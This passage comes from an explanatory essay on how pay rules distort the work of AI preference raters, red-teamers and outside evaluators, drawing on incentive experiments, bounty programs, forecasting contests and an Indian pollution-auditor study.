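| Finding spelling mistakes | 1.3 more found, out of 20 |
| Telling whether two images are identical | More correct answers |
| Copying handwriting | No clear effect |
| Transcribing accented speech | No clear effect |

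In the image task, workers who could earn the bonus did better than workers paid a flat $1.50, even though $1.50 was the most anyone in the bonus group could earn. The advantage therefore came from tying pay to results, not from paying more. This is some of the best evidence that rewards can improve careful work.

The bonuses failed where effort made little difference. People who took longer did better in the proofreading and image tasks, but time and accuracy had no clear relationship in the handwriting and speech transcription tasks. Workers copying handwriting already got about 95% of the words right without a bonus, which left little room to improve. Those transcribing speech got only about 75% right, but if they couldn't understand an accent, no bonus would help them. Ho and colleagues suggest running a small trial at a flat rate and checking whether people who spend longer do better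 work. The trial is cheap, but it can mislead because slow workers may differ from fast ones in other ways.

Preference labeling probably includes some tasks where extra effort improves the rating and some where it doesn't. A rater who spends ten more minutes on two answers to a medical question may discover that one of them invents a drug interaction, but ten more minutes on two birthday poems may not change her mind. Among the early experiments, a 2011 study by Christopher Harris is the closest to preference labeling. Workers rated how well job applications fit a job description, and those offered bonuses for agreeing with a human-resources expert took longer and rated more accurately.

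The size of a bonus and its terms also matter. In the proofreading task, a 5-cent bonus had little or no effect. For bonuses between zero and one dollar, workers found about 1.4 more mistakes per extra dollar, and the gains slowed as the bonus grew. Shaw and colleagues offered only 3 cents on top of a 30-cent fee, which may explain why they saw so little difference between many of their schemes.

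Asking workers to find 25% of the mistakes others had found worked about as well as asking for 75%, but asking for 100% brought no clear improvement, perhaps because some people gave up. Asking for "at least 5" mistakes worked much worse than asking for 25%, although 25% came to five mistakes at most. Workers given a percentage didn't know how many mistakes there were, and may have aimed higher to be safe. A buyer who announces an easy, exact standard may get work that only just meets it.

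Researchers who hire online workers still rarely apply these lessons. *Incentive-Tuning* (Kaur, Salimzadeh and Gadiraju, 2026) reviewed 97 studies, published up to November 2023, in which online workers made decisions with help from AI. Most described a basic fee and 52 described a bonus, but the researchers had usually set the amounts by rule of thumb. Only 12 discussed how pay might have affected the results. The few that varied the stakes had mixed findings. In one, rewards affected how much people over-relied on the AI, and in another, the money at stake had no effect on how much people trusted it.

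### Checking work that has no right answer

Ho and colleagues could pay for quality because they had inserted the spelling mistakes themselves. For preferences, the natural substitute is to have an expert label some of the same pairs and measure how often the rater agrees, but Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) show in *How Humans Help LLMs* why this works poorly.

In their model, a rater judges each pair carefully with probability η and otherwise flips a coin. The chance that she agrees with the expert is

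1/2 + 2η(p − 1/2)(q − 1/2),

where p is the chance that a careful rater prefers the first answer and q is the chance that the expert does. Suppose that careful people split 60 to 40 on a pair, and the expert is like any other careful person. A careful rater then agrees with the expert 52% of the time, and one who flips a coin agrees 50% of the time. If every pair were this close, a buyer would need nearly 7,000 checks to tell the two raters apart with a 5% chance of error either way. If every pair split 90 to 10, the careful rater would agree 82% of the time, and about 20 checks would be enough.

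Real datasets contain both close and clear pairs. Liu and colleagues calculated how many checks these datasets would require if the checker had the best possible information about how people divide on each pair. Three of the four datasets needed between 100 and 500 checks per rater to reduce the risk of error to a reasonable level. If a rater labels 1,000 pairs a week, an expert might have to check several hundred of them. A buyer who can afford that could have the experts do the labeling instead, but their work would also need to be checked.

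Their alternative is to show raters some pairs twice and count how often they give the same answer. If δ is the share of pairs on which even a careful rater is effectively guessing, the chance that her two answers match is

1/2 + η(1 − δ)/2.

With δ at 0.1, a rater who is always careful matches herself 95% of the time, compared with 50% for one who always flips a coin. These rates don't depend on how much other people disagree about the pair, and the buyer doesn't need an expert. In the researchers' calculations, this self-consistency check usually needed fewer samples than expert checks to distinguish careful raters from careless ones, especially on closely divided pairs.

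But careless raters can be consistent. Someone who always picks the longer answer matches herself 100% of the time, more often than the careful rater in the example. A rater may also remember her first answer and repeat it. And the calculations assumed that careful raters seldom contradict themselves. Liu and colleagues didn't test this by showing raters the same pair twice.

### Gold questions and the size of the bonus

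Buyers can also mix in gold questions, which have known answers, and pay a bonus to raters who get enough of them right. The bonus has to be large enough to make care worthwhile. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a rater labels 200 pairs, 10 of which are gold questions, and passes if she gets at least 8 of those right. If she is careful, she gets each one right 90% of the time and passes 93% of the time. If she is careless, she gets each one right 50% of the time and passes 5% of the time. Taking care over the whole batch costs her $7 in time and effort. She will do it if

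(0.93 − 0.05) × bonus > $7,

so the buyer needs to offer about $8.

The bonus stops working if she can recognize the gold questions. She can answer those ten carefully, which costs her about 35 cents, and guess the other 190, which saves her $6.65. She still passes 93% of the time. Raising the bonus won't help, because she is just as likely to earn it either way. If she can recognize only five of the ten, she passes 36% of the time while guessing the rest, and the buyer would have to offer a bonus of about $12 to make careful work worthwhile.

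Raters can learn to recognize gold questions if a buyer reuses a small set and the raters compare notes. A bonus gives them more reason to try. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (Liu, Cai and colleagues, 2025) recommends using between a few tens and a hundred gold questions, which should look like the ordinary ones and have clear answers. Clear answers matter because if people would split evenly on a question, a wrong answer doesn't show how carefully the rater read it.

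The researchers looked for such questions using a reward model, an AI system trained on human preferences to score answers. They selected the pairs of answers it was most confident about. On most of the six datasets they examined, the model's choices matched the existing labels for more than 90% of the tenth of pairs with the highest confidence.

They then recruited 90 people through Prolific to choose the safer of two answers to each of nine questions. Two of the nine were checks. Half the raters saw checks that looked like the other questions, while the rest saw checks containing an obvious instruction to select a particular answer. Everyone earned a basic fee, plus a bonus of half that amount if they got both checks right.

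| Accuracy on the other seven questions | Passed both checks | Failed at least one |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden gold questions | 92.2% | 81.1% |
| Obvious instructions | 90.3% | 83.3% |

Both kinds of check separated better raters from worse ones. The gap was wider with the hidden questions, but with only 45 people in each half, that difference could easily be due to chance. The experiment also doesn't show that the bonus made anyone more careful, because every rater could earn it. It is better evidence that a buyer can use gold questions to decide which raters to keep.

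Using more gold questions makes a test more accurate, but it can also help a rater work out how much less care she can safely take. Suppose the buyer judges ten batches together, with 100 gold questions, a pass mark of 80 and a bonus of $80. Care now costs the rater $70 across the ten batches, or $1.75 for each percentage point of accuracy above 50%. A rater who gets 86% right passes about 96% of the time, while one who gets 90% right almost always passes. Going from 86% to 90% costs her $7 but adds less than $3 to her expected bonus, so she has reason to take less care.

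Paying in proportion to the number of correct answers avoids this, because each additional correct answer still earns the rater money. In *How Humans Help LLMs*, the buyer loses something by not seeing the rater's effort directly, and more checks reduce that loss. Once there are many checks, quadrupling their number cuts the loss to about a quarter under proportional pay, but only to a little under half with a pass mark. These results assume that raters dislike risk and correctly work out what is in their interest. Raters who don't know the pass mark may behave differently.

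### Rushing

Under a piece rate, a rater's hourly earnings depend on her speed. At 50 cents a comparison, a rater who spends six minutes on each one earns $5 an hour, and one who spends two minutes earns $15. If her work still passes the buyer's checks, the faster rater loses no money by missing an error late in the second answer.

Mercor points out that instructions for this kind of work change constantly. When a new rule makes each comparison take longer, raters earn less per hour unless the piece rate is raised. They can then protect their income only by working faster or choosing easier items.

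Hourly pay removes this reason to rush, but buyers can bring it back with time limits. To control costs, Mercor suggests capping the paid time for each task, though it warns that raters will then avoid complex ones. In September 2025, the Guardian reported that the time limit for one rater, who worked on Google's AI through the contractor GlobalLogic, had fallen from 30 minutes a task to 15. She had to read, fact-check and rate answers of about 500 words each, and she came to doubt the quality of her own work. This is one person's account, but it shows how a time limit can make an hourly job feel like piecework, because a rater who doesn't rush may lose the job, even though rushing earns her no extra pay.

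Companies could add to this pressure by ranking raters on speed. They publish little about how they rank people, so it is hard to tell how common this is. The online workers in Barankay's experiment became less productive after learning their rank, even though they had no quota.

### Guessing the majority's answer

A buyer without an answer key may pay raters for agreeing with one another. This can work well when a question has a right answer, since careful people tend to find it. Shaw and colleagues found that threatening raters with losing money for disagreement was one of the two best schemes they tried. When raters are asked for their preferences, the same rule rewards them for hiding unusual opinions.

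Suppose a rater expects 80% of other raters to choose the longer answer on a typical pair. She reads a pair carefully and prefers the shorter answer because it is more accurate, so she now expects 30% of the others, rather than the usual 20%, to choose it too. If she earns a dollar for matching another rater chosen at random, she can expect 30 cents for an honest answer and 70 cents for choosing the longer one. She would do even better by always choosing the longer answer without reading, since that also saves time.

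In *Incentives to Counter Bias in Human Computation*, Faltings, Jurca and colleagues tested a bonus called peer truth serum, meant to correct biases that raters share. It pays more for agreement on an answer that is usually rare. In the example, the buyer could divide the dollar by each answer's usual share, which gives $1.25 for matching on the longer answer and $5 for matching on the shorter one. The rater would then expect $1.50 for honestly choosing the shorter answer and about 88 cents for choosing the longer one.

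In experiments, the scheme corrected such biases and made answers more accurate. It requires the buyer to have a good estimate of how common each answer usually is. It also assumes that a rater who holds an unusual opinion will think it more likely that others share it. Raters who can communicate could defeat the scheme by agreeing to choose whichever answer pays most.

### Handing the task to an AI

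A rater can paste two long answers into a chatbot in seconds instead of spending minutes reading them. Veniamin Veselovsky and colleagues estimated in 2023 that about 30% of online workers used a language model when asked to summarize a text. Asking workers not to use one and making it harder to copy and paste cut that share by about half. Preference raters may be less likely to use a model, because they only have to choose an answer, not write one. But models have become far more capable since that study, and a rater can now expect one to give a plausible judgment on almost any pair.

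The usual quality checks are bad at catching this. A good model should get nearly all the gold questions right, particularly if the buyer selected them because another model was certain of the answers. It will probably also give much the same answer when a pair appears twice and agree with the majority on clear cases. In the earlier bonus example, a rater who used a model that got 98% of gold questions right would almost always pass, with hardly any effort. A bonus large enough to make careful rating worthwhile would therefore make cheating even more attractive.

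Labels that raters get from a chatbot might still satisfy a buyer who only wants accuracy, though that buyer could have asked a model directly at much lower cost. A developer who uses the labels to learn what people want would also pick up the chatbot's biases, such as any toward long or flattering answers. Paying by the hour doesn't solve this, because a rater can let a chatbot do the work and still report the full time. Mercor mentions software that tracks hours and provides some accountability for how people did the work. This may catch a rater who uses a chatbot on the same computer, but not one who uses her phone.

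### Raters who contradict themselves

Raters who are trying to do the job properly can also produce poor labels. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) studied two datasets in which people had scored similar material more than once. The material was chatbots' answers in PRISM and requests to a chatbot in PluriHarms, where people scored how harmful each request was from 0 to 100. The researchers used software to find closely similar items scored by the same person, and counted a gap of at least 15 points between the scores as inconsistent.

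By this measure, about 20% of the similar pairs in PRISM and 36% of those in PluriHarms were inconsistent. The typical PRISM rater was inconsistent on more than half of their pairs. The overall rate is much lower, presumably because some steadier raters contributed many more pairs than others. The PluriHarms figure may be too high, because four of its seven pairs of requests differed in ways that should have affected the score.

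Some contradictions are hard to explain as a change of mind. One person scored the same exchange of greetings 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. Another scored two requests for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems 100 and 0, although the requests differed only in wording.

The researchers examined 44 cases in PRISM where a rater gave different scores to the same answer from the same model to the same question. They judged that in 25 of them the rater had no real opinion to report. In another 14, the rater seemed to have formed an opinion on the spot. For example, one person scored a chatbot's neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model 87 once and 54 another time, perhaps because it looked balanced the first time and evasive the second. Only four cases suggested confusion or careless reading. However, the researchers inferred all this from the text and the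 scores, and a careless rater could have produced many of the same numbers.

These inconsistencies can change what a developer concludes. In PluriHarms, the more consistent half of raters gave average harm scores about 13 points higher than the less consistent half. Removing the most inconsistent raters changed the majority's verdict on whether a request was harmful in 18.6% of cases. Ghafouri and colleagues infer that inconsistency makes judgments more permissive. But a rater who scores nearly everything close to 100 can't contradict herself by much, so the scale may explain part of the link. Ghafouri and colleagues also leave open whether removing these raters would produce a better model.

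Pay may not have caused any of this. The main analysis doesn't test pay, and the inconsistencies persisted among people who passed attention checks. Raters' demographic, political and psychological traits explained little or none of the difference between them, so a buyer couldn't easily screen out inconsistent people in advance. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) suggests that moment-to-moment shifts in a rater's state may also change her judgments. This is hard to check because the data available to researchers usually contain only the question, the answers and the choice.

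This is a problem for the self-consistency check, which works best if careful raters seldom contradict themselves. If they often do, a buyer who withholds a bonus for inconsistency will punish some people who are doing their best. Others will learn to follow a simple rule, such as scoring every greeting 50, which makes them look reliable without giving the buyer any more information. Where raters have no opinion, letting them say so would probably help more than a bonus. Ghafouri and colleagues note that people's answers in ordinary surveys change dramatically when "I don't know" becomes an option.

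A developer can also deal with unreliable labels after collecting them. *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (2026) describes a method that estimates each rater's reliability from the labels and uses the estimates to weight the labels in training, and reports that this improved the resulting models. The method works best when the data record who gave each label, but one of the study's two datasets lacked that information. A careful rater with unusual views may look unreliable, because the method infers the right answers from the raters' labels. But if the estimates don't affect pay, she has no financial reason to hide those views.

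## Which payment rules reduce the distortion?

The best-tested remedy is to recheck a random sample of the work and to stop anyone with a stake in the result from choosing and paying the worker. In an experiment with pollution auditors in India, a package of such rules cut false reports by about 80%. Most other remedies rest on theory, simulations or the advice of people who run bounties. Some of them would raise the share of valid submissions partly by keeping honest people out.

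| Remedy | Evidence | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Random rechecks, assigned auditors and a central fund | Tested elsewhere | Doing some of the work twice |
| Hidden gold questions | Tested on AI work, for choosing raters | Finding questions with clear answers |
| Choosing winners partly by lottery | Only proposed | The best entrant often loses |
| Scoring forecasters against their best rivals (WOMAC) | Tested elsewhere, on past forecasts | Complexity |
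| Reputation thresholds and submission caps | Recommended by a bounty platform, without figures | Fewer newcomers or fewer reports |
| Deposits and submission fees | Only proposed, with simulations of fees | Honest entrants pay too |
| Hiding or delaying leaderboards | Tested elsewhere, with mixed results | Less feedback |
| A quality floor before any novelty bonus | Only proposed | Beginners may earn nothing |
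| Flat-fee or salaried evaluators | In use on AI work, without a comparison | No reward for extra effort |

### Pollution auditors in India

The Indian state of Gujarat requires many heavily polluting plants to hire a private auditor, who measures their emissions three times a year and reports to the regulator. The plant normally chose and paid the auditor. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) worked with the regulator to test a different arrangement. Under the existing rules, plants were paying about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) per audit, although a proper audit of a typical plant in the study cost around 40,000. Some auditors were evidently inventing readings.

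The researchers checked the auditors' readings by sending independent engineers, unannounced, to measure the same pollutants at the same places. The auditors had reported that 93% of plants met the limit for particles in boiler smoke, but 59% of the engineers' readings exceeded it. Across all pollutants, about 29% of the auditors' readings falsely showed a plant within the limit.

The experiment put about half of 473 plants, chosen at random, under new rules. The researchers assigned each of these plants an auditor at random and paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees per audit from a central fund. Engineers rechecked a random 20% of the readings. In the second year, pay also depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the engineers'. The most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, which kept average pay the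 same.

By the end of the second year, the new rules had cut false reports of compliance by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. Audit firms that worked under both sets of rules at once reported more violations under the new ones, so the improvement didn't come only from attracting more honest firms.

Plants under the new rules also polluted less, by 0.21 standard deviations about six months after the last audits. The reduction came from the dirtiest plants, which faced the heaviest penalties, and the share of readings within the limits barely changed. The size of the effect is uncertain because a few plants under the old rules had extremely high readings. When the researchers capped the top 1% of readings, the difference fell to 0.11.

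Duflo and colleagues tested the rules only as a package, so they can't say how much each one contributed. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began at the start of the second year, which suggests that the bonus helped. But the researchers estimate that an auditor who took real readings instead of inventing them would spend about 26,000 rupees more per plant. The most accurate auditors earned only 17,500 rupees more than the least accurate, so on pay alone, inventing readings would still have been more profitable. Auditors presumably also feared losing future work or their certification, and an accuracy bonus may need a similar threat to be effective.

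The researchers put the cost of the reform, including cleaner equipment, at around $1,300 per plant and the benefits at $7,300, but they call these numbers "far from definitive".

### What an AI developer could copy

Random rechecks are the easiest part to copy. A developer could have a second team regrade a random 20% of the red-team findings that a vendor has graded, and pay the vendor more when the grades match. This works less well for preference ratings, because careful raters often disagree.

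A report of no faults is also harder to recheck. An engineer can measure the smoke again, but a second red team that finds nothing hasn't shown that the model has no faults. A developer could instead plant a few known faults in a test version of a model and count how many each evaluator reports.

A developer can't create an independent central fund alone, because it would still control the money. Rehse and colleagues propose that developers pay an independent organizer to recruit the red-teamers and validators, much as companies pay for outside financial audits. Red-teamers would earn more for finding more faults, so a developer could save money by fixing faults beforehand. But if the developer also chose the organizer, the organizer would have the same reason to be lenient as the Gujarat auditors did. Several developers could avoid this by paying into a shared fund and letting a regulator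 assign the evaluators.

Accurate reports changed what the plants did because the regulator was willing to act on them. In the year before the experiment, it had cut off the utilities of about 10% of the plants at least once. Better evaluations of AI models may achieve much less if nobody can penalize a developer whose model does badly.

### Contests that reward honest forecasts

One way to stop forecasters from exaggerating to win a prize is to choose the winner by lottery and give better forecasts better odds. With the ten forecasters in the earlier example, who all believed that an event had a 70% chance of happening, the organizer could set each one's chance of winning at

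1/10 + (average penalty of the other nine − her own penalty) / 10.

If all ten report 0.7, each has a 10% chance of winning. If one reports 1 instead, her expected squared error rises from 0.21 to 0.30, and her chance of winning falls to 9.1% rather than rising to 70%.

However, the lottery is bad at finding the best forecaster. Even someone who knew for certain what would happen, and so had a penalty of zero, would win only about 12% of the time.

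Asking more questions helps, but it may take a great many. In *WOMAC*, Srinivasan, Lin and colleagues (2025) discuss ELF, which holds a lottery on every question. The number of questions ELF needs to identify the best of n forecasters grows in proportion to n log n, compared with log n for an ordinary contest with honest entrants. Going from 10 entrants to 100 would therefore multiply the number of questions by about 20 under ELF, but only by 2 in the ordinary contest. Another scheme, which adds random noise when choosing the winner, needs far fewer questions than ELF but makes forecasts only approximately honest. Srinivasan and colleagues know of no important competition that has used either scheme, and think organizers dislike choosing winners by chance.

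Their own mechanism, WOMAC (short for "Wisdom of the Most Accurate Crowd"), involves no lottery. It scores each forecaster against the average forecast of her most accurate rivals instead of against what happened. Suppose an event with a 5% chance happens. A forecaster who had said 6% would get a penalty of 0.88 in an ordinary contest. If her best rivals averaged 4%, WOMAC would give her a penalty of 0.0004. A lucky guess therefore counts for much less, so forecasters have less reason to gamble.

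The researchers applied WOMAC to two past forecasting competitions, one with 1,683 forecasters and 50 yes-or-no questions and the other with 304 forecasters and 58 questions. In both, WOMAC scores on some questions predicted people's accuracy on the rest better than ordinary scores did. But the entrants competed under other rules, so the data can't show whether WOMAC would make people more honest. The researchers prove that, under certain assumptions, nobody gains by lying when the contest scores people against the true probability and everyone else is honest. They have no such proof for WOMAC itself, because its incentives are too complex to analyze easily.

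WOMAC could also penalize a forecaster for knowing something that her best rivals don't. If she correctly says 95% and they say 50%, she gets a penalty of about 0.20 instead of almost zero. This is a serious drawback for a buyer who wants unusual knowledge.

AI evaluators may have a simpler way to reduce the incentive to gamble, which arises largely because a single yes-or-no outcome is weak evidence of the underlying probability. A developer could ask forecasters what share of 10,000 test runs a model will fail, then carry out the runs. The result would be very close to the model's true failure rate on that test, so luck would matter less. The developer could also drop the prize and pay each forecaster according to her own score, but would then have to pay everyone.

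### Limits on who can submit

A bounty program can restrict entry by accepting reports only from people with a good record, capping the number of reports each person can send, or taking a deposit that people lose if their report is invalid.

Michael Daniel of the Cyber Threat Alliance, an industry group, suggests lowering rewards to discourage junk reports. Katie Moussouris, who pioneered bug bounties at Microsoft, doubts that this would be enough, because even modest payments attract people who can have an AI do the work cheaply. Computer Weekly's *Vulnerability reports* quotes them both, as well as the bounty platform HackerOne, which recommends "stronger gating and filtering", clear rules and consistent action against careless submissions. HackerOne doesn't compare the share of valid reports with and without these limits, and it stands to benefit from the advice because its customers rely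 on it to filter reports.

A deposit should discourage guessing because guessers lose it more often than careful reporters do. If reporters must put down $10 and lose it when a report is invalid, a guess with a 1% chance of earning $500 loses them about $4.90 on average. A careful report with a 50% chance of earning the same reward still earns them $245 on average, before counting the work.

A higher valid rate doesn't necessarily mean that the buyer finds more faults. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a program receives 80 guesses that are right 1% of the time and 20 careful reports that are right half the time. A deposit stops all the guesses but also puts off five of the careful reporters:

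| | No deposit | $10 deposit |
|---|---|---|
| Reports | 100 | 15 |
| Real faults, on average | 10.8 | 7.5 |
| Valid rate | 11% | 50% |
| Cost of checking, at $400 per report | $40,000 | $6,000 |

The buyer saves $34,000 on triage but misses about three real faults. That trade may be good for minor bugs and terrible for faults that could help someone build a weapon.

The careful people who stay away probably include newcomers, who don't yet know what the buyer will accept, and people for whom $10 is a lot of money. Others may not trust the buyer, which gains from every deposit it keeps. An independent body could hold the deposits, and the buyer could refund people who make honest mistakes.

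A reputation threshold is harder on newcomers than a cap on unchecked reports, because someone with no record can't get in by being careful. When Google raised its bounties, a few unusually productive people reported to the program for the first time, and a strict threshold might have excluded them. A cap of two unchecked reports at a time, for example, would let newcomers in and give people a reason to send their best reports first. A cap slows down a skilled person with many real findings, but the program could raise it each time she submits a valid report.

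### One person with many accounts

Someone who can open a second account can get around a cap or leave a bad reputation behind, and may also be able to win more than one prize. In Gray Swan's 2025 agent contest, each person could score only once per target on each model, so a second account would have let someone score again with the same attack. Prizes for newcomers have the same weakness unless the organizer checks entrants' identities.

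*Who Moved the Frontier?* (Zanolini and Le, 2026) examines contests in which people or AI agents take turns improving a shared solution, such as by making a computer program faster. Zanolini and Le applied one contest's published prize rules to the record of one of its tracks. A solver who took first prize in the second period would have earned $6,000, but could have earned $9,600 by splitting the same improvements between two accounts and taking both first and second prize. Zanolini and Le don't claim that anyone did this.

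Their remedy is to pay for the amount of improvement, at prices fixed in advance. Someone who raises the best score from 4 to 14 then earns the same however many steps or accounts she uses. A rough equivalent in red-teaming would be to pay once for each distinct fault, no matter how many accounts report it. This removes the gain from extra accounts, but if only the first report earns anything, it gives people a reason to rush.

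Luck is harder to deal with. Zanolini and Le prove that, under the kind of random variation they assume, any rule that pays for real improvements and never takes money back must also pay something on average for useless entries. In one of their tests, a single-run check accepted a program 8 times out of 20 even though the only change was a renamed variable.

One proposed rule charges a fee for every submission, at least as large as what a useless one can expect to earn by luck. In simulations, someone who submitted 100 copies of the current best solution made $6,172 on average without a fee, and lost about $5 with a fee of $61.78 per submission. Honest entrants paid about $124 in fees on earnings of $1,005. But the fee works only if the organizer knows how much scores can vary by luck. A cheat whose entries were twice as noisy as expected still made $10,036.

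Zanolini and Le prefer a fee to a deposit, which they consider costly. They point out that a person who owes money can abandon a new account. A bounty program that takes a small deposit with each report would partly avoid this problem, because someone using a new account would have to pay it too.

A fee makes the most sense where an expert has to read each submission. In a red-teaming contest with automated judges, even failed attempts are useful because they show how hard a model is to break, and a fee would discourage them. Organizers could instead verify winners' identities before paying them, though this would deter people who want to remain anonymous.

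### Leaderboards and quality floors

The mixed evidence on rankings is a reason to hide ranks from hourly raters, but not necessarily from people who have chosen to compete.

Hiding people's methods makes them harder to copy. In the contest that Zanolini and Le replayed, everyone could see the best solution. If the whole prize pool had gone to whoever held the best score at the end, someone could have copied the final solution, added the smallest recorded improvement and taken all $20,000. Under Zanolini and Le's rule, the copier would have earned $2.48. Gray Swan's temporary ban on sharing successful attacks gives some protection against copying, but several people may then spend days finding the same fault. An organizer could reduce this waste by announcing which kinds of fault people had already found, without explaining how to produce them.

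The novelty bonus made red-teamers' findings less harmful but no more novel. A quality floor is meant to fix this by paying only for findings that are harmful enough. An organizer might pay $5 for any reply that judges consider seriously harmful, and up to $5 more if it is also original. A harmless reply would earn nothing, so people would know to make an attack work before trying to make it unusual. If the floor is too high, beginners may earn nothing and give up. People may also stop looking for more serious faults once they pass the floor, so the rule seems best suited to harms with a fairly clear threshold.

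### Evaluators who earn the same whatever they find

A flat fee or salary gives people no financial reason to exaggerate, copy an old finding or rush to be first, but it also gives them none to search hard. In Gujarat, auditors earned a flat fee in the first year, with rechecks but no accuracy bonus, and from the start they reported more pollution than auditors under the old rules. Duflo and colleagues think higher pay without monitoring would have changed little, because auditors could simply have kept the extra money.

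Salaried evaluators already do some AI red-teaming. An employee of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and found several new vulnerabilities. Nobody ran a bounty on the same systems at the same cost, so we can't tell from this example whether salaries or bounties work better.

AI companies have recently begun to let outside evaluators work inside them. Anthropic announced in October 2026 that a METR team had started to receive access similar to an employee's (*An update on independent evaluators*). In November, OpenAI named four assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire (*Our first phase of embedded assessments*). Apollo Research is sending six people for four months (*A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations*, 2026). Transluce's project is a six-week review of OpenAI's own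 tests for behavior such as deception (*Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*).

Some pay terms are public. Anthropic says evaluators should not hold shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially. In a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), OpenAI said it had paid some outside consultants for earlier testing, but that payment was "not conditioned on the content of their findings."

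These principles rule out a bonus for a favorable report, but they leave open who decides whether an evaluator gets another contract. In Gujarat, an auditor with a reputation for leniency could expect more work. OpenAI's pilots last only weeks or months, so its assessors may hope for an extension while they write their reports. Even an unpaid evaluator may want to keep its access. Paying evaluators from a central fund and assigning them at random would reduce this pressure, provided the companies had to admit whoever was assigned.

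The evaluators' independence also depends on what they can see and publish. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, argues that OpenAI gives evaluators less than the employee-level access its chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) omits most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic removed it and said the aim was to protect confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk and disclose that they relied on evidence readers could not see. Apollo Research has negotiated a similar right to explain the limits of its work at OpenAI.
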